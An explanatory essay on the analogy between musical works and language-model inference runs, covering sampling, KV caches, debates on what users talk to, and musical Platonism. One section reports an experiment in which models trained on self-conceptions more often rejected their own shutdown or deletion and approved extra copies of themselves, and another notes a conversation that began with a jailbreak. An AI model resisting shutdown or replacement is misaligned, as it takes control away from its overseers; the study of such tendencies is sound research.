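# Musical works and performances as an analogy for language model inference runs

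## What a musical work is and what an inference run is

Beethoven's Fifth Symphony is a musical work, a piece that orchestras can play any number of times. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can also be used repeatedly. Each time someone sends it a prompt, a computer executes the model from the first input to the last word of the reply, which engineers call an inference run. The analogy uses the relation between a symphony and its performances as a guide to the relation between a model and its runs. Philosophers have argued about musical works and their performances since the nineteenth century, so there are many ideas to borrow, but how many apply to models depends on the details of both music and models.

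### The puzzle about musical works

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytic Perspectives in the Philosophy of Music* points out that Bach's *Musical Offering* is not in any one place, whereas the Mona Lisa is in the Louvre.

A musical work is distinct from its manuscript and its printed copies. Beethoven completed his handwritten score of the Fifth Symphony in March 1808, according to the Beethoven-Haus Bonn's *Symphony no. 5 (C minor) op. 67*. The Berlin State Library now holds a 306-page manuscript in Beethoven's hand, which has its own record in the Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek's *Sinfonien; orch; c-Moll; op.67*. But hardly anyone who knows the symphony has seen those pages, and it would still exist if they burned. The printed copies can't be the symphony either, since there are thousands of them and only one symphony. People do say things like "this score is Beethoven's Ninth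 Symphony", but many already accepted that this was incorrect by the time the German philosopher Eduard von Hartmann discussed that sentence in 1888, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of the Ontology of Art* (2011). Some works have no authoritative score at all. Stephen Davies's *Works of Music* (2021) gives the example of *Teruna jaya*, a Balinese piece from a tradition in which musicians learn their parts by ear and direct teaching.

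The other candidate is a performance. The Fifth was first performed on 22 December 1808 in Vienna, in a bitterly cold theatre, during a concert of more than four hours, by an orchestra that had rehearsed once. The cold and the limited rehearsal were features of that performance, not of the symphony, which still existed after the audience went home.

In *The Work of Music and the Problem of Its Identity* (1986), the Polish philosopher Roman Ingarden argues that a work and its performance cannot be the same thing, because some statements are true of one and false of the other. In his account, a performance starts and ends at particular times and never happens again, and its sound comes from a definite place in the room. The work has no such place and still exists after each performance. During a performance, the second movement begins only after the first has ended, whereas in the work all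 the movements exist together in a fixed order, like the terms of a mathematical series. In an extreme case, Arturo Toscanini conducted the first movement of Beethoven's Fifth in September 1943, after Mussolini's fall, and held back the other three until Germany's defeat in May 1945, so his performance has a twenty-month gap that is not part of the symphony.

Ingarden also denies that the work is an experience. It cannot be part of the composer's mind, because it outlives the composer, or part of a listener's, because it still exists after the listening ends. The work is therefore neither physical nor mental, and he wonders where it could be "lying in wait" between performances. Numbers are also neither physical nor mental, but a musical work, unlike a number, is composed at a particular time.

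### Work, score, performance, type and token

For Davies, a musical work is made of sound and can be repeated while remaining the same piece. The *sound structure* of Beethoven's Fifth is the pattern of sounds it prescribes, from the four-note opening to the last C major chord, considered apart from who composed it and when. The separate term is useful because two composers in different centuries could in principle write the same notes, and philosophers disagree about whether they would have composed one work or two.

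A *score* is a set of written instructions for performers, which Davies paraphrases as "if you would perform my work, do thus and so!" A *performance* is an event in which people produce the sounds of the work by following those instructions. In *playback*, a device produces the sound and no one performs, as when a gramophone plays the first recording of the Fifth, made in 1910. Some works exist only for playback. Davies's example is Edgard Varèse's *Poème électronique*, an electronic piece from the late 1950s.

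A score leaves some choices to the performer, and these make up the performer's *interpretation*. Beethoven marked the first movement *allegro con brio*, fast and with vigour; some conductors take the opening bars at that speed, and others slow them down to give them weight. The room for interpretation varies from work to work. Davies calls "Happy Birthday" a thin work because it fixes little beyond a tune, its words and an implied harmony, and a Mahler symphony a thick one because it also fixes the instruments, phrasing and dynamics. Even a thick score doesn't fully determine the sound. Ingarden notes that a score specifies a kind of instrument and only the playing settles the exact tone colour, so a performance is definite in every detail, unlike the work, if the work is just what the score determines.

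Philosophers often describe the relation between a musical work and its performances with a distinction that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce introduced in 1906. The word "the" appears about twenty times on a printed page of English, yet the language has only one word "the". Peirce called the one word a *type* and each of the twenty occurrences a *token* of it, a single thing or event that is "in some single place at any one instant of time". In *Types and Tokens*, David Liebesman treats "Hey Jude" as a type and its particular performances as the standard examples of its tokens. Likewise, an orchestra that plays the Fifth on Friday and again on Saturday has played one symphony and given two performances. The distinction separates these two ways of counting but does not explain what a type is.

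Computer scientists use the word "token" differently, to mean a chunk of text such as a word or part of a word. In Peirce's terms, each chunk that a language model can output is a type, and each occurrence of that chunk in a reply is a token of that type.

Three positions on what the type is matter for the comparison. The first two treat musical works as abstract objects, which have no location in space (numbers are usually thought to be an example). *Platonism* holds that these works exist eternally and that composers discover them. *Creationism*, which is unrelated to the religious doctrine, holds that composers bring them into existence. According to Jerrold Levinson in *The ontology of music* (1998), composers do this by indicating a musical structure in a particular historical setting. *Nominalism* holds that there are no abstract works, only concrete things such as scores, copies and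 performances. Some sources use these labels differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Music* (2007) treats the first two positions as simple and complex forms of Platonism, and its nominalism includes theories that keep works but identify them with collections of performances.

### What happens during an inference run

The *architecture* of a language model is the set of operations it performs and their order. Its *weights* are the numbers set by training, billions of them in a large model. Together, the architecture and weights determine a function, a rule that gives one output for each input. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) uses "model" for this abstract function, as does this section. A *weight file* is a stored copy of the weights.

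Suppose a user types "The orchestra began to". Software splits the prompt into tokens, perhaps one per word, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The *forward pass* then takes these vectors through a stack of similar blocks, each with two main parts. An attention layer carries information between positions in the text, so that the processing of "began" can draw on "orchestra". A second layer then works on each position separately. After the last block, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In this example, "play" gets 0.6, "tune" 0.3 and "leave" 0.1, ignoring the thousands of tokens with tiny probabilities.

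The function stops once it has produced these probabilities. The surrounding software then chooses a word by drawing one of the tokens at random according to them, a step called *sampling*. In effect, it generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "play" if the number is below 0.6, "tune" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "leave" otherwise.

Two settings affect the draw. *Temperature* sharpens or flattens the probabilities beforehand. At a low temperature "play" takes up nearly the whole range, and at a high one the three words have closer to equal chances. The *seed* is the starting number for a pseudorandom generator, the procedure computers usually use to get random numbers. The generator turns the seed into a long sequence that looks random but is always the same for a given seed. Two runs with the same prompt, settings and seed will therefore produce the same text, as long as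 the computed probabilities are also the same.

Say the draw gives "tune". The software appends it, the text is now "The orchestra began to tune", and the whole procedure repeats to find the word after that. The loop continues until the draw produces a special token that marks the end of the sequence, as *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes, or until the output reaches a length limit. Each new token thus depends on the prompt and on everything drawn so far, and one early draw can send the rest of the reply elsewhere. The formula in *PrefillShare* (2026) expresses this compactly:

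$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t}; \theta)$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $Y$ is a reply of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at step $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the reply tokens before it, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the reply gets longer. If every token in a reply of 200 tokens had a probability of 0.9, the whole reply would have a probability of about 7 in 10 billion, so a second run with fresh random numbers would almost certainly differ from it somewhere. The weights stay the same at every step, so $\theta$ has no subscript $t$.

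### How earlier text stays available

In practice, servers don't repeat the full computation for the whole text at every step, because that would waste a lot of work. When the forward pass processes a token, each attention layer computes two extra vectors for it, a *key* and a *value*. Beckmann and Butlin describe the key as an index to the kind of information at that position and the value as the information itself. A later token gets a third vector, a *query*. The better the query matches an earlier key, the more the corresponding value contributes to processing the later token. Keys and values do not change when new text arrives, so the server stores them in the KV cache.

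The cache divides a run into two phases. During *prefill* the machine processes the entire prompt in parallel, stores its keys and values, and produces the first new token. During *decode* it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) explains that at each decode step the machine needs to compute keys and values only for the latest token.

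Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions through the cache (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 earlier tokens), and that each link carries a vector of 128 numbers. The cache is working memory. If the server deletes it, the server can rebuild it from the text and the weights, and the run doesn't change the weights.

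### One weight file, many conversations

In a conversation with a chatbot, each user message starts a new run, whose input is the conversation so far plus the new message. If the server has kept the keys and values from earlier turns, it processes only the added tokens. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls this operation append prefill.

A company with many users copies the weight file to many machines, and each machine serves many conversations at once, mostly because this is cheaper. In the decode phase, a processor spends its time fetching weights and stored keys and values from memory and does little arithmetic with them, so it is more efficient to fetch the weights once and use them for many requests. *AlignedServe* (2026) mentions batches of hundreds of requests, though the caches for that many requests can take more memory than the processor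 has. One pass through a single copy of the weights can therefore advance many unrelated runs by one token each.

Conversely, Beckmann and Butlin point out that a single operation may be spread over several processors. They repeat an example from the philosopher David Chalmers in which a server in New York handles one turn of a conversation, a server in Texas the next and one in California the third. Unlike two concerts, which need separate playings of the first movement, two runs can share the computation of their opening. When two requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot, the server can compute the keys and values for that text once and use them for both. According to *Tutti* (2026), this reduces the cost per token by up to about 90 percent.

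Still, all of these runs go back to one model, much as the concert in the cold theatre and Toscanini's interrupted performance go back to one symphony, which makes the comparison attractive. It ought to help us decide whether the model is the file, the function, something its developers brought into existence, or only a convenient way of talking about many copies and runs. Beckmann and Butlin need an answer because they want to know which part of such a system, if any, could be a mind. The comparison ought also to clarify how a run relates to the model, and whether it is more like a concert or a playing of the 1910 disc. Runs differ from one another, as performances do, but a conductor who slows down the opening of the Fifth has decided to do so, and it is far from clear that anything in a language model's run corresponds to that decision when the random draw gives "tune" where another run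 had "play".

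## Deciding which part of the AI system corresponds to the work

Philosophers compared software with music well before chatbots were common. *Software is an Abstract Artifact* (Nurbay Irmak, 2012) distinguishes four things that people might mistake for a program. The algorithm is a sequence of instructions, independent of any programming language. The text is the code that expresses those instructions in one language. A copy, such as one on a hard drive, gives a physical object the disposition to carry out the instructions, and an execution is the event in which a computer carries them out. Irmak compares these, in order, to a sound structure, a score, a copy of the score and a performance.

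Irmak argues that a program is not its execution, its copy, its text or its algorithm. Switching off a computer ends an execution of Windows 7 but doesn't change Windows 7. Breaking an installation disc destroys only one copy. Firefox 3 had different texts for Windows and the Mac, so the program can't be its text. Irmak also denies that a program is its algorithm, because updates change the algorithm while users still have the same program.

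Borchert (2023), in *Computer Programs and Musical Compositions as Technical Artifacts*, compares the stages of making a program with those of making a piece of music. The program stages come from Raymond Turner, a philosopher of computer science. A *specification* states what a program should achieve, a *symbolic program* states how, and a *physical program* is the process running on a particular machine. Turner's example is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others (6 for 12 and 18). Its definition determines the correct output for every pair of numbers before anyone has chosen a method. A programmer then picks an algorithm and writes it out, and a computer runs it.

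In Borchert's musical analogy, the specification is a composer's aim of conveying a character's feelings in a film scene. The notes are the symbolic program, and playing them on a particular instrument is the physical program. Borchert admits that the match is imperfect. No one can prove that a melody conveys grief the way a mathematician can prove that an algorithm computes the greatest common divisor, but anyone with the score can check whether the pianist played the written notes.

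### What changes with a trained network

A language model seems easy to place on Irmak's list. The weight file is a copy, the inference run is an execution, and the model, as an abstract function, roughly corresponds to the algorithm.

Turner's stages fit less well because the order changes. With the greatest common divisor, the function came first and the program had to match it. The developers of a language model choose an architecture, training data and a procedure for adjusting the weights. The procedure then sets billions of weights that nobody chose individually, and the developers test the model to find out what function it computes. They have aims, but an aim such as "give helpful answers" doesn't determine how probable each next token should be, so there is no complete specification against which to prove the weights correct. In this respect the developers resemble the film composer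 more than Turner's programmer, although the composer did choose the notes.

The weights also specify far more than a score does. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token prompts, and the weights fix the probability of every reply to each. A score specifies one sequence of sounds, with some details left to the performer, and Borchert notes that conventional music takes no inputs.

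In *The Layered Ontology of Models, Resolving the Epistemological Crisis of AI*, Sun objects that the word "model" lumps together code, parameters and behaviour, and proposes five layers to replace it. Some of the mappings below only work if "model" means a running system, because a function doesn't perform or compose anything.

### Four ways to match the parts

| Mapping | What it explains | What has no counterpart | How a wrong choice shows |
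|---|---|---|---|
| Model as work, run as performance | One model has many runs and outlasts each of them | The prompt and the performer | A sonnet and a corrected tax form count as performances of one piece |
| Prompt as score, model as performer | Different models give different replies to one prompt | A set of notes that the reply must contain | "Paris" counts as a performance of a question about France |
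| Model as instrument, user as player | The system responds to any input and is silent without one | A piece that the player already knows | The user gets the credit for a letter in a language the user can't read |
| Model as composer, output as new work | Replies can be new, and people can copy and reuse them | Performance, and a composer who changes by composing | Every reply of "Yes" counts as a composition |

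Treating the model as the work fits several facts about chatbots. A run has a date, a location and an end, and the model has none of these. Ingarden drew the same contrast between a performance and a work. Deleting one copy of the weight file does not destroy the model, just as burning one printed score does not destroy the work. However, two runs of one model may not share a sentence if their prompts differ, whereas two performances of Beethoven's Fifth have nearly all their notes in common, so a listener who knows one can recognise the other.

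One way to fix the analogy is to treat the model and a prompt together as the work. The pair determines a set of output probabilities, and repeated runs on the same prompt tend to resemble each other. But then each new prompt defines a different work, and the model looks more like a huge catalogue of works than a single symphony. This approach also leaves nothing to correspond to the orchestra.

Treating the prompt as the score at least gives the prompt a role in the analogy. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, compares a language model to an actor in an improvised stage performance, who can take on whatever character the conversation calls for. The comparison to a score works best when the instructions are long. *Meeting Aria*, an article that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 generated in July 2026, concerns an AI persona called Aria whose documents include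 forty-five essays. An earlier Claude model had drafted the first of this material. The experimenters loaded all of it into a model three generations newer than any that had run Aria before, and the article describes the result as "her score, played by a new instrument". The one person who knew the earlier Aria well recognised the voice but couldn't say how alike the two were.

Most prompts are unlike scores. Someone who asks for the capital of France hasn't written a piece for others to play. A reply needn't contain any words from the prompt, whereas a correct performance contains the notes in the score. A six-word request can also lead to a two-thousand-word reply, in which case the model would be adding far more than "Happy Birthday" leaves to its performers. In a conversation, each run also takes the earlier replies as part of its input, as if every page of a score included a transcription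 of how the pianist had played the previous page.

Comparing the model to an instrument accounts better for the variety of prompts. A piano can sound any combination of keys, including ones no one has tried, and it is silent until someone plays it. But a pianist who presses middle C knows what will sound, and the skill in a good performance is mostly the pianist's. A user who knows no French can ask for a letter in French and get one, so the model must supply skill that an instrument does not.

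The composer mapping places that skill in the system, so each reply is a new work that people can copy, read aloud or, if it is a program, run. Any performance happens after the inference run has finished. The mapping fails to capture how composing changes a composer, since Beethoven brought the experience of writing the Fifth Symphony to the Seventh, while a run leaves the weights unchanged. It also makes composition too easy, because two runs that each return only the word "Yes" would count as two acts of composition.

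Each of these mappings can be useful for a limited purpose, as long as an argument uses only one of them. Someone switches mappings if they say a chatbot can't be at fault because a model is like a symphony, then say it deserves credit because a model is like a composer. Only the first mapping treats the model as the musical work, so theories of musical works apply most directly to that mapping.

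### What a user talks to

In 2025, Chalmers asked what people are talking to when they talk to a language model. Beckmann and Butlin list his five requirements for an answer. The thing must actually process the inputs and produce the outputs, persist through the conversation, have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, and form a single system. The beliefs and desires that a theory assigns to it must also match the ones it appears to have. These beliefs and desires need not be real mental states. A system has what Chalmers calls *quasi-beliefs* if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it believes something, so a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them too.

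According to Beckmann and Butlin, he gives three reasons why the abstract model can't be the answer. The model is an abstract object, which need not have any instance in the world. It doesn't change during a conversation, whereas an instance does. Even when computers run it, its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no single characterisation fits. On abstractness, Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, says bluntly that weights are numbers, and numbers can't compute anything until hardware does something with them.

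Like a model, a symphony is abstract, and Beethoven's Fifth makes no sound unless someone performs it or plays a recording. The Fifth also stays the same during a concert, as the model does during a run. But the model's capacity for wildly different behaviour has no parallel in the symphony. Conductors disagree about the opening bars, but faithful performances of the Fifth do not differ nearly as much as a model's runs can.

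However, people can truthfully say they heard the Fifth last night because they heard a performance of it. A user might talk to the model in the same indirect way, by talking to one of its runs. But a conversation requires something that takes in a question and answers it, while a work can be heard without doing anything. So Chalmers's conclusion seems right for conversation, but his first reason can't be that abstract objects are always inaccessible, because people do hear symphonies.

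Chalmers considers three alternatives to the model:

- A *physical instance* is a piece of hardware that runs the model for some period. It does compute, but given how companies serve their models, no piece of hardware need stay with one user throughout.
- A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever hardware does the work. Chalmers defends the reality of virtual things with the example of an Amazon shopping cart, as *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains. Many machines around the world implement the cart, and shoppers can still put things in it.
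- A *thread* is a series of instances in which each receives the conversational history of the one before.

Chalmers prefers the thread. Some chatbots switch models partway through a conversation, for example from a fast model to one that reasons at length. A virtual instance of the fast model ends at the switch, but the thread continues. The abstract for his Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the things we talk to as virtual entities bound to "conversation-based memory threads".

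A physical instance is something like an orchestra, and a virtual instance is something like a performance. How a thread fits the analogy depends on whether the model corresponds to the work or the performer. If the model is the work, a thread that switches models is like a concert that begins with one symphony and continues from the middle of another, which nobody would call a single performance. If the model is the performer, the switch is like a second pianist taking over at the slow movement, and the audience may reasonably say that it heard a single performance.

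### Whether anything lasts from one step to the next

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that none of these candidates persists through a conversation as an interlocutor. He calls the impression that someone is there throughout the "persisting interlocutor illusion". Each step is a separate processing event, connected to the others by a transcript and similar weights. Birch compares this with British patients who used to see one family doctor and now see a different one each time. Passing detailed transcripts to a new doctor doesn't make the new doctor the same person as the old one. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Birch considers only individual forward passes and physical implementations plausible candidates for consciousness.

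Beckmann and Butlin reply that the transcript is a small part of what connects the steps. Some of what the stored keys and values carry forward resembles beliefs or intentions. They cite an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote the rhyming line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A pattern of activity representing "rabbit" had already appeared at the line break, before Claude had produced any of the second line, and attention carried it forward to influence the words leading up to "rabbit". This experiment is also the best support for the composer mapping, because it shows that a run can have something like a plan.

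Beckmann and Butlin use the same example to argue against threads. If a different model takes over after "His hunger", it can't use the old keys and values, because they are meaningful only within the network that computed them. The new model has to process the transcript from the start, and may plan a line about a lifelong habit. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that one conversation can involve two successive minds, if it involves any.

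When the same model moves to another server, the new server again usually rebuilds the keys and values from the transcript, but this time they are identical to the originals except for small rounding differences. Beckmann and Butlin accept two readings of this: either a new virtual instance starts by repeating its predecessor's history, or one virtual instance continues after an interruption. That concession helps Birch somewhat, because the cache then holds nothing that the transcript and the weights don't already determine. It is still disputed whether a faithful reconstruction continues the earlier process or only resembles it. Music has no close parallel, since an orchestra that takes over at the third movement doesn't have to play the first two.

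Birch also argues that because sampling is random, the internal states at one step don't determine the states at the next, which he thinks leaves too little continuity. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* responds with the example of a person who lists five possible actions with probabilities, lets a random device choose one and commits to the result. If the device picks a walk, which had a probability of 10 percent, the person who goes for the walk is still the one who wrote the list. This shows that a random choice need not break continuity, but the example assumes a continuing person, so it doesn't show that there is one in the chatbot's case.

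Congdon thinks even threads are too coarse a unit. Some networks send each token through a different subset of their weights, and in principle a program could alternate between two companies' models token by token and still get a coherent reply. So if threads exist at all, Congdon argues, they exist at the level of a single token and the context that produced it. Beckmann and Butlin have an answer for the first case, because all tokens still go through the same attention layers, which keeps the connections between positions intact. Two alternating models would need separate caches, which makes them much harder to treat as one continuing process. In the musical comparison, a single forward pass would be about as long as a note, so an inference run, with its internal links from token to token, is a more natural counterpart to a performance.

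Another candidate for the work is the *persona*, a stable character, such as the helpful assistant, that a model can adopt in many conversations. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment by Lu and colleagues, who had three open models answer questions in 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and compared the internal activity. In one of the models, four directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation between roles, and the main direction ran from the assistant to more fantastical characters. Personas therefore have some recognisable structure inside the network, and they are repeatable, as works are. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) proposes a related candidate, the functional self, and adds that two systems could share one and still be separate subjects whose welfare might matter. The shared self would then be the type, and the separate subjects its tokens.

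### What language models output about themselves

Asking a chatbot may not settle which part of the AI system corresponds to the work. Shanahan tried this with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, in a conversation whose transcript runs to 43,000 words. The conversation opened with a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around the restrictions on what a model will say. When asked what it meant by "I", Claude replied that each conversation brings a new "me" into existence, "a one-time performance that will never be perfectly recreated".

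The reply is only partly right about the technology. Separate conversations did run independently, but a fixed seed can make a run repeatable. Claude models also use the metaphor inconsistently. *Meeting Aria* again treats each conversation as a performance, but the work performed is a persona, and the model that runs it is the instrument.

Shanahan finds such passages useful as imagery but doesn't treat them as reports of an inner life. He lists several things "I" might refer to, including the abstract model, the running process, all the instances running at one time, and the model together with the state of one conversation. He sees no need to choose among them. When a chatbot outputs "our interaction will help me to improve", "me" has to refer to something beyond the conversation, because any improvement would come from later training. When it denies making a remark that the user found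 in another window, "I" refers to something within one conversation.

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested the effects of training language models to hold a particular self-conception. They further trained each of five open models on five self-conceptions separately, producing 25 variants. The self-conceptions identified "I" with the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The training data for each was 1,200 short dialogues that stated what "I" refers to and when it ceases to exist. Hao and Ho used another model to check that the dialogues expressed no wishes, value judgements or claims about consciousness.

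Two of the definitions come close to parts of the musical analogy. Under the weights variants, anything with the same weights is the same individual "wherever and however it runs", much as the Fifth is the same symphony in any hall. Under the instance variants, even a replay of the same conversation is a different individual, which resembles Ingarden's claim that a performance happens only once.

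Hao and Ho then gave each variant scenarios with fixed options, usually drawing 64 responses per scenario. In one, a maintainer proposed to end the thing the variant identified with. In others, the variant had to decide whether an identical deployment elsewhere was itself, whether to accept shutdown with that deployment as its replacement, and whether to approve an extra copy with no practical use. The figures are averages over the five models.

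| Self-conception | Change in rejecting the end of its own referent (percentage points) | Identical deployment "is me" (%) | Accepts an identical replacement (%) | Approves an extra copy of itself (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | – | under 1 | 47 | 15 |
| Weights | +45 | 70 | 74 | 53 |
| Instance | +52 | 0 | 11 | 24 |
| Family | +27 | 39 | 74 | 42 |
| Goal | +8 | 80 | 95 | 43 |
| Preferences | +24 | 83 | 84 | 45 |

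When a proposal threatened something other than the variant's own referent, rejection fell in 14 of 20 comparisons, so the training didn't simply make the variants more protective of everything. The weights variants became more likely to reject deleting their parameters, but they mostly accepted shutdown when the same parameters would continue elsewhere. They accepted it only 18 percent of the time when an unrelated model would replace them. The 39 percent for the family variants probably understates how far they identified with the copy, because when they answered no, they typically described both deployments as parts of one lineage.

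The results are limited because Hao and Ho trained with a single random seed, used another language model to identify the choices, and tested only hypothetical scenarios. The variants only picked options in writing, and none had the means to copy itself or resist a shutdown.

Even so, the experiments are a reason not to use self-descriptions as evidence for a mapping. An answer to "is that copy me?" is good evidence only if different facts would have produced a different answer. In all 25 variants, weights, runs and copies were related in the same way, yet the share of yes answers ranged from 0 to 83 percent, depending on which 1,200 dialogues Hao and Ho had used. The unmodified models' near-unanimous "no" is no better as evidence, since it also came from training. Claude's "one-time performance" came from training and a long conversation about selfhood that began with a jailbreak.

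## Treating the model as an eternal abstract object (Platonism)

A chatbot's descriptions of itself can't settle what a model is, but theories of musical works may help. Platonism needs the least adjustment to fit models, because many mathematicians already regard functions as timeless, and Platonists think of symphonies in much the same way. The best-known Platonists about music are Peter Kivy and Julian Dodd. Both draw a good deal on Nicholas Wolterstorff, who wrote *Works and Worlds of Art* (1980).

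### The argument from repeatability

Dodd (2008), in *Musical Works*, begins by contrasting Vaughan Williams's Oboe Concerto with Constable's painting *The Hay Wain*. A forger who reproduces the painting perfectly has made a second painting that looks like the first. But if one orchestra plays the concerto in Leeds while another plays it in Oslo, both audiences hear the concerto itself. The performances are occurrences of the work, while the forgery is only a copy. The argument then goes as follows:

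1. Musical works are repeatable, in the sense that one work can have many occurrences.
2. The best explanation is that works are types and their performances are tokens.
3. A type exists whenever the property associated with it exists.
4. Properties of this kind exist eternally.
5. So musical works exist eternally, and composers discover them.

Dodd supports the second premise partly by elimination. If the concerto were the set of its performances, one extra performance would have made it a different concerto, because a set could not have had different members. The concerto doesn't seem to be a property either, since a property is only a way in which performances resemble each other. A type avoids these problems because it is identified by the condition something must meet to be one of its tokens, and that condition stays the same however many performances take place.

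Dodd's *Defending Musical Platonism* (2002) defends the third and fourth premises at length. The concerto is associated with the property of being a sound event that meets the concerto's condition, and if that property exists, so does the type. A review of Dodd's 2007 book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes his example for the eternity of properties, being a son of Lincoln. Dodd thinks that a property is "nothing but a condition", and that the condition for being Lincoln's son was the same in 1066 as in 1845, even though nobody in 1066 could have had the property or even raised the question.

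One might reply that the condition mentions Lincoln, and it's unclear what the condition could have been before he existed. Patterns of sound are an easier case for Dodd, because "three short Gs and a long E flat" doesn't mention anyone. *Julian Dodd's Musical Platonism* rejects more of the theory, denying both that types exist eternally and that a condition on tokens determines a type's identity. Even the first premise is less secure than it looks. In a survey described on Christopher Bartel's page at Appalachian State University, participants broadly accepted that works are repeatable, but in a much narrower way than philosophers would probably accept.

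### Types without parts or histories

Dodd also holds that types have no parts or structure. He uses Wolterstorff's idea of *analogical predication* to explain how we can still truly say that Beethoven's Fifth has four movements. "The polar bear is a mammal" is true, although no abstract type has fur or produces milk, because it means that anything that is a polar bear must be a mammal. Similarly, "the Fifth has four movements" means that a correct performance of it must have four movements.

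Dodd (2004) argues in *Types, continuants, and the ontology of music* that types are also unchanging and could not have been otherwise. A composer who revises a score therefore moves from one type to another. If Bruckner had completed his Ninth Symphony, the result would have been a different symphony from the unfinished one we have.

Treating a musical work as a property seems to leave no room for mistakes in performance. Irmak, in *Against the Property Theory of Musical Works*, points out that an event either has a property or lacks it. If the Fifth were the property of containing all the prescribed notes, an orchestra that missed one would not have played the Fifth. The philosopher Nelson Goodman accepted this result. Widening the property to cover every small deviation would make all those deviations count as correct.

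Wolterstorff's solution is the *norm-kind*, which Dodd calls a norm-type. It specifies what a properly formed token is like but allows improperly formed ones. A three-legged polar bear is still a polar bear, and an orchestra whose horn player cracks a note has still performed the Fifth, though with a flaw. According to *A Realist Approach to Categorizing Musical Works* (Cantabrana, 2022), Dodd requires that a performance not lack too many of the prescribed properties. This limit is vague, as is our ordinary sense of when a bad performance stops being a performance of the piece.

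Wolterstorff holds that composers select the properties a correct performance must have. The norm-kind existed all along, but it became a musical work only when someone composed it, much as a person exists for years before becoming a mayor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who think works come to exist through human action, although on his account only the norm-kind's status as a work is new.

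### Applying the view to a model

Dodd's types are types of event, and a function isn't one, so strictly speaking the counterpart of the concerto is the type of event in which a machine runs the model. Each inference run is a token of this type, which is eternal by the third and fourth premises. Platonists about mathematics don't need those premises, since they already hold that functions exist eternally. The difference matters little for what follows.

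Training usually starts from random weights. The training program measures how badly the network predicts some text, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Nearly every adjustment gives a different function. On the Platonist view, these functions always existed, and the developers move through them until they stop at one. Dodd thinks something similar happens when a composer revises. In a passage quoted in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review, the composer works through "different, but related items" until he takes himself to be finished.

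It also follows that deleting every copy of the weight file does not destroy the model. The function would still exist, as the Fifth would if all the scores burned and everyone forgot it. According to Cantabrana, neither Kivy nor Dodd finds the indestructibility of works especially worrying. The function's continued existence would be little comfort to a developer who had lost the only copy of the weights, because nobody could run the function any more. Training again from a different random start would almost certainly produce a different function.

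Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, selects a different model and leaves the original as it was. By this count, Hao and Ho's five originals and 25 variants were thirty models. Engineers also often round a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory. Most would call the result the same model, but it generally computes a slightly different function and so counts as another one.

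Platonism conflicts with Irmak's observation that users still have the same program after an update. A Platonist can answer that a chatbot's name passes from one function to the next, as a job title passes from one person to the next.

### Counting the possible files and melodies

The number of functions that training could select from is finite if the architecture and the number format are fixed. Take a model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each. Its weight file contains $70 \times 10^9 \times 16 = 1.12 \times 10^{12}$ bits, and each bit can be 0 or 1, so the number of possible files is

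$$2^{1.12 \times 10^{12}}$$

This number has about 337 billion digits. The list includes every model that anyone will ever store in this format with this architecture, but the vast majority of its entries would output gibberish. There are fewer functions than files, because swapping two units within a layer, along with their weights, changes the file but not the function.

Damien Riehl, a lawyer and programmer, and the programmer Noah Rubin did a similar enumeration for melodies. Their All the Music project used a program to generate every twelve-note sequence drawn from eight pitches, partly to help songwriters accused of copying tunes they had never heard. There are $8^{12}$ such sequences, or about 68.7 billion. At three bits per note, they would take up about 309 gigabytes, a little more than two of the 140-gigabyte weight files above.

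If composing a melody only meant being the first to write it down, Riehl and Rubin composed many of the 68.7 billion melodies their All the Music program produced. Dodd's account gives a reason to say they didn't. He describes composition as "creative discovery", in which a composer considers possibilities and selects one, whereas the program rejected nothing. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review gives his example of Bach considering various endings for a piece.

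A complete list also doesn't help you find a good melody. To pick one out, you need its position on the list, which is a twelve-digit number in base 8 with one digit for each note, so the position is just the melody in another notation. Similarly, the position of a weight file on a list of all possible files is a number 1.12 trillion bits long, which is the file itself. A programmer could write a few lines of code that would output every possible model, given unlimited time and storage, but this wouldn't bring them any closer to having a useful one.

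Training is more like composing than enumeration is, because it rejects almost every possible file. A million adjustments would produce at most about a million of them, and the training data guide each step. But nobody considers the intermediate versions as Bach considered his endings. The developers may compare a few finished versions and choose one, which is probably the closest they come to a composer's selection.

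### Why a function is an easier case than a symphony

Platonism seems more plausible for functions than for symphonies. Hazlett's *Against Repeatable Artworks* (2013) argues that there are no repeatable artworks, because they would have to be abstract, and abstract objects have all their properties essentially, while artworks don't. To resist this conclusion, a Platonist about music has to deny something that sounds like common sense, such as that Beethoven could have given the Fifth a quiet ending. Few people have a similar intuition about functions. The squaring function, for example, could not have given 10 for the input 3.

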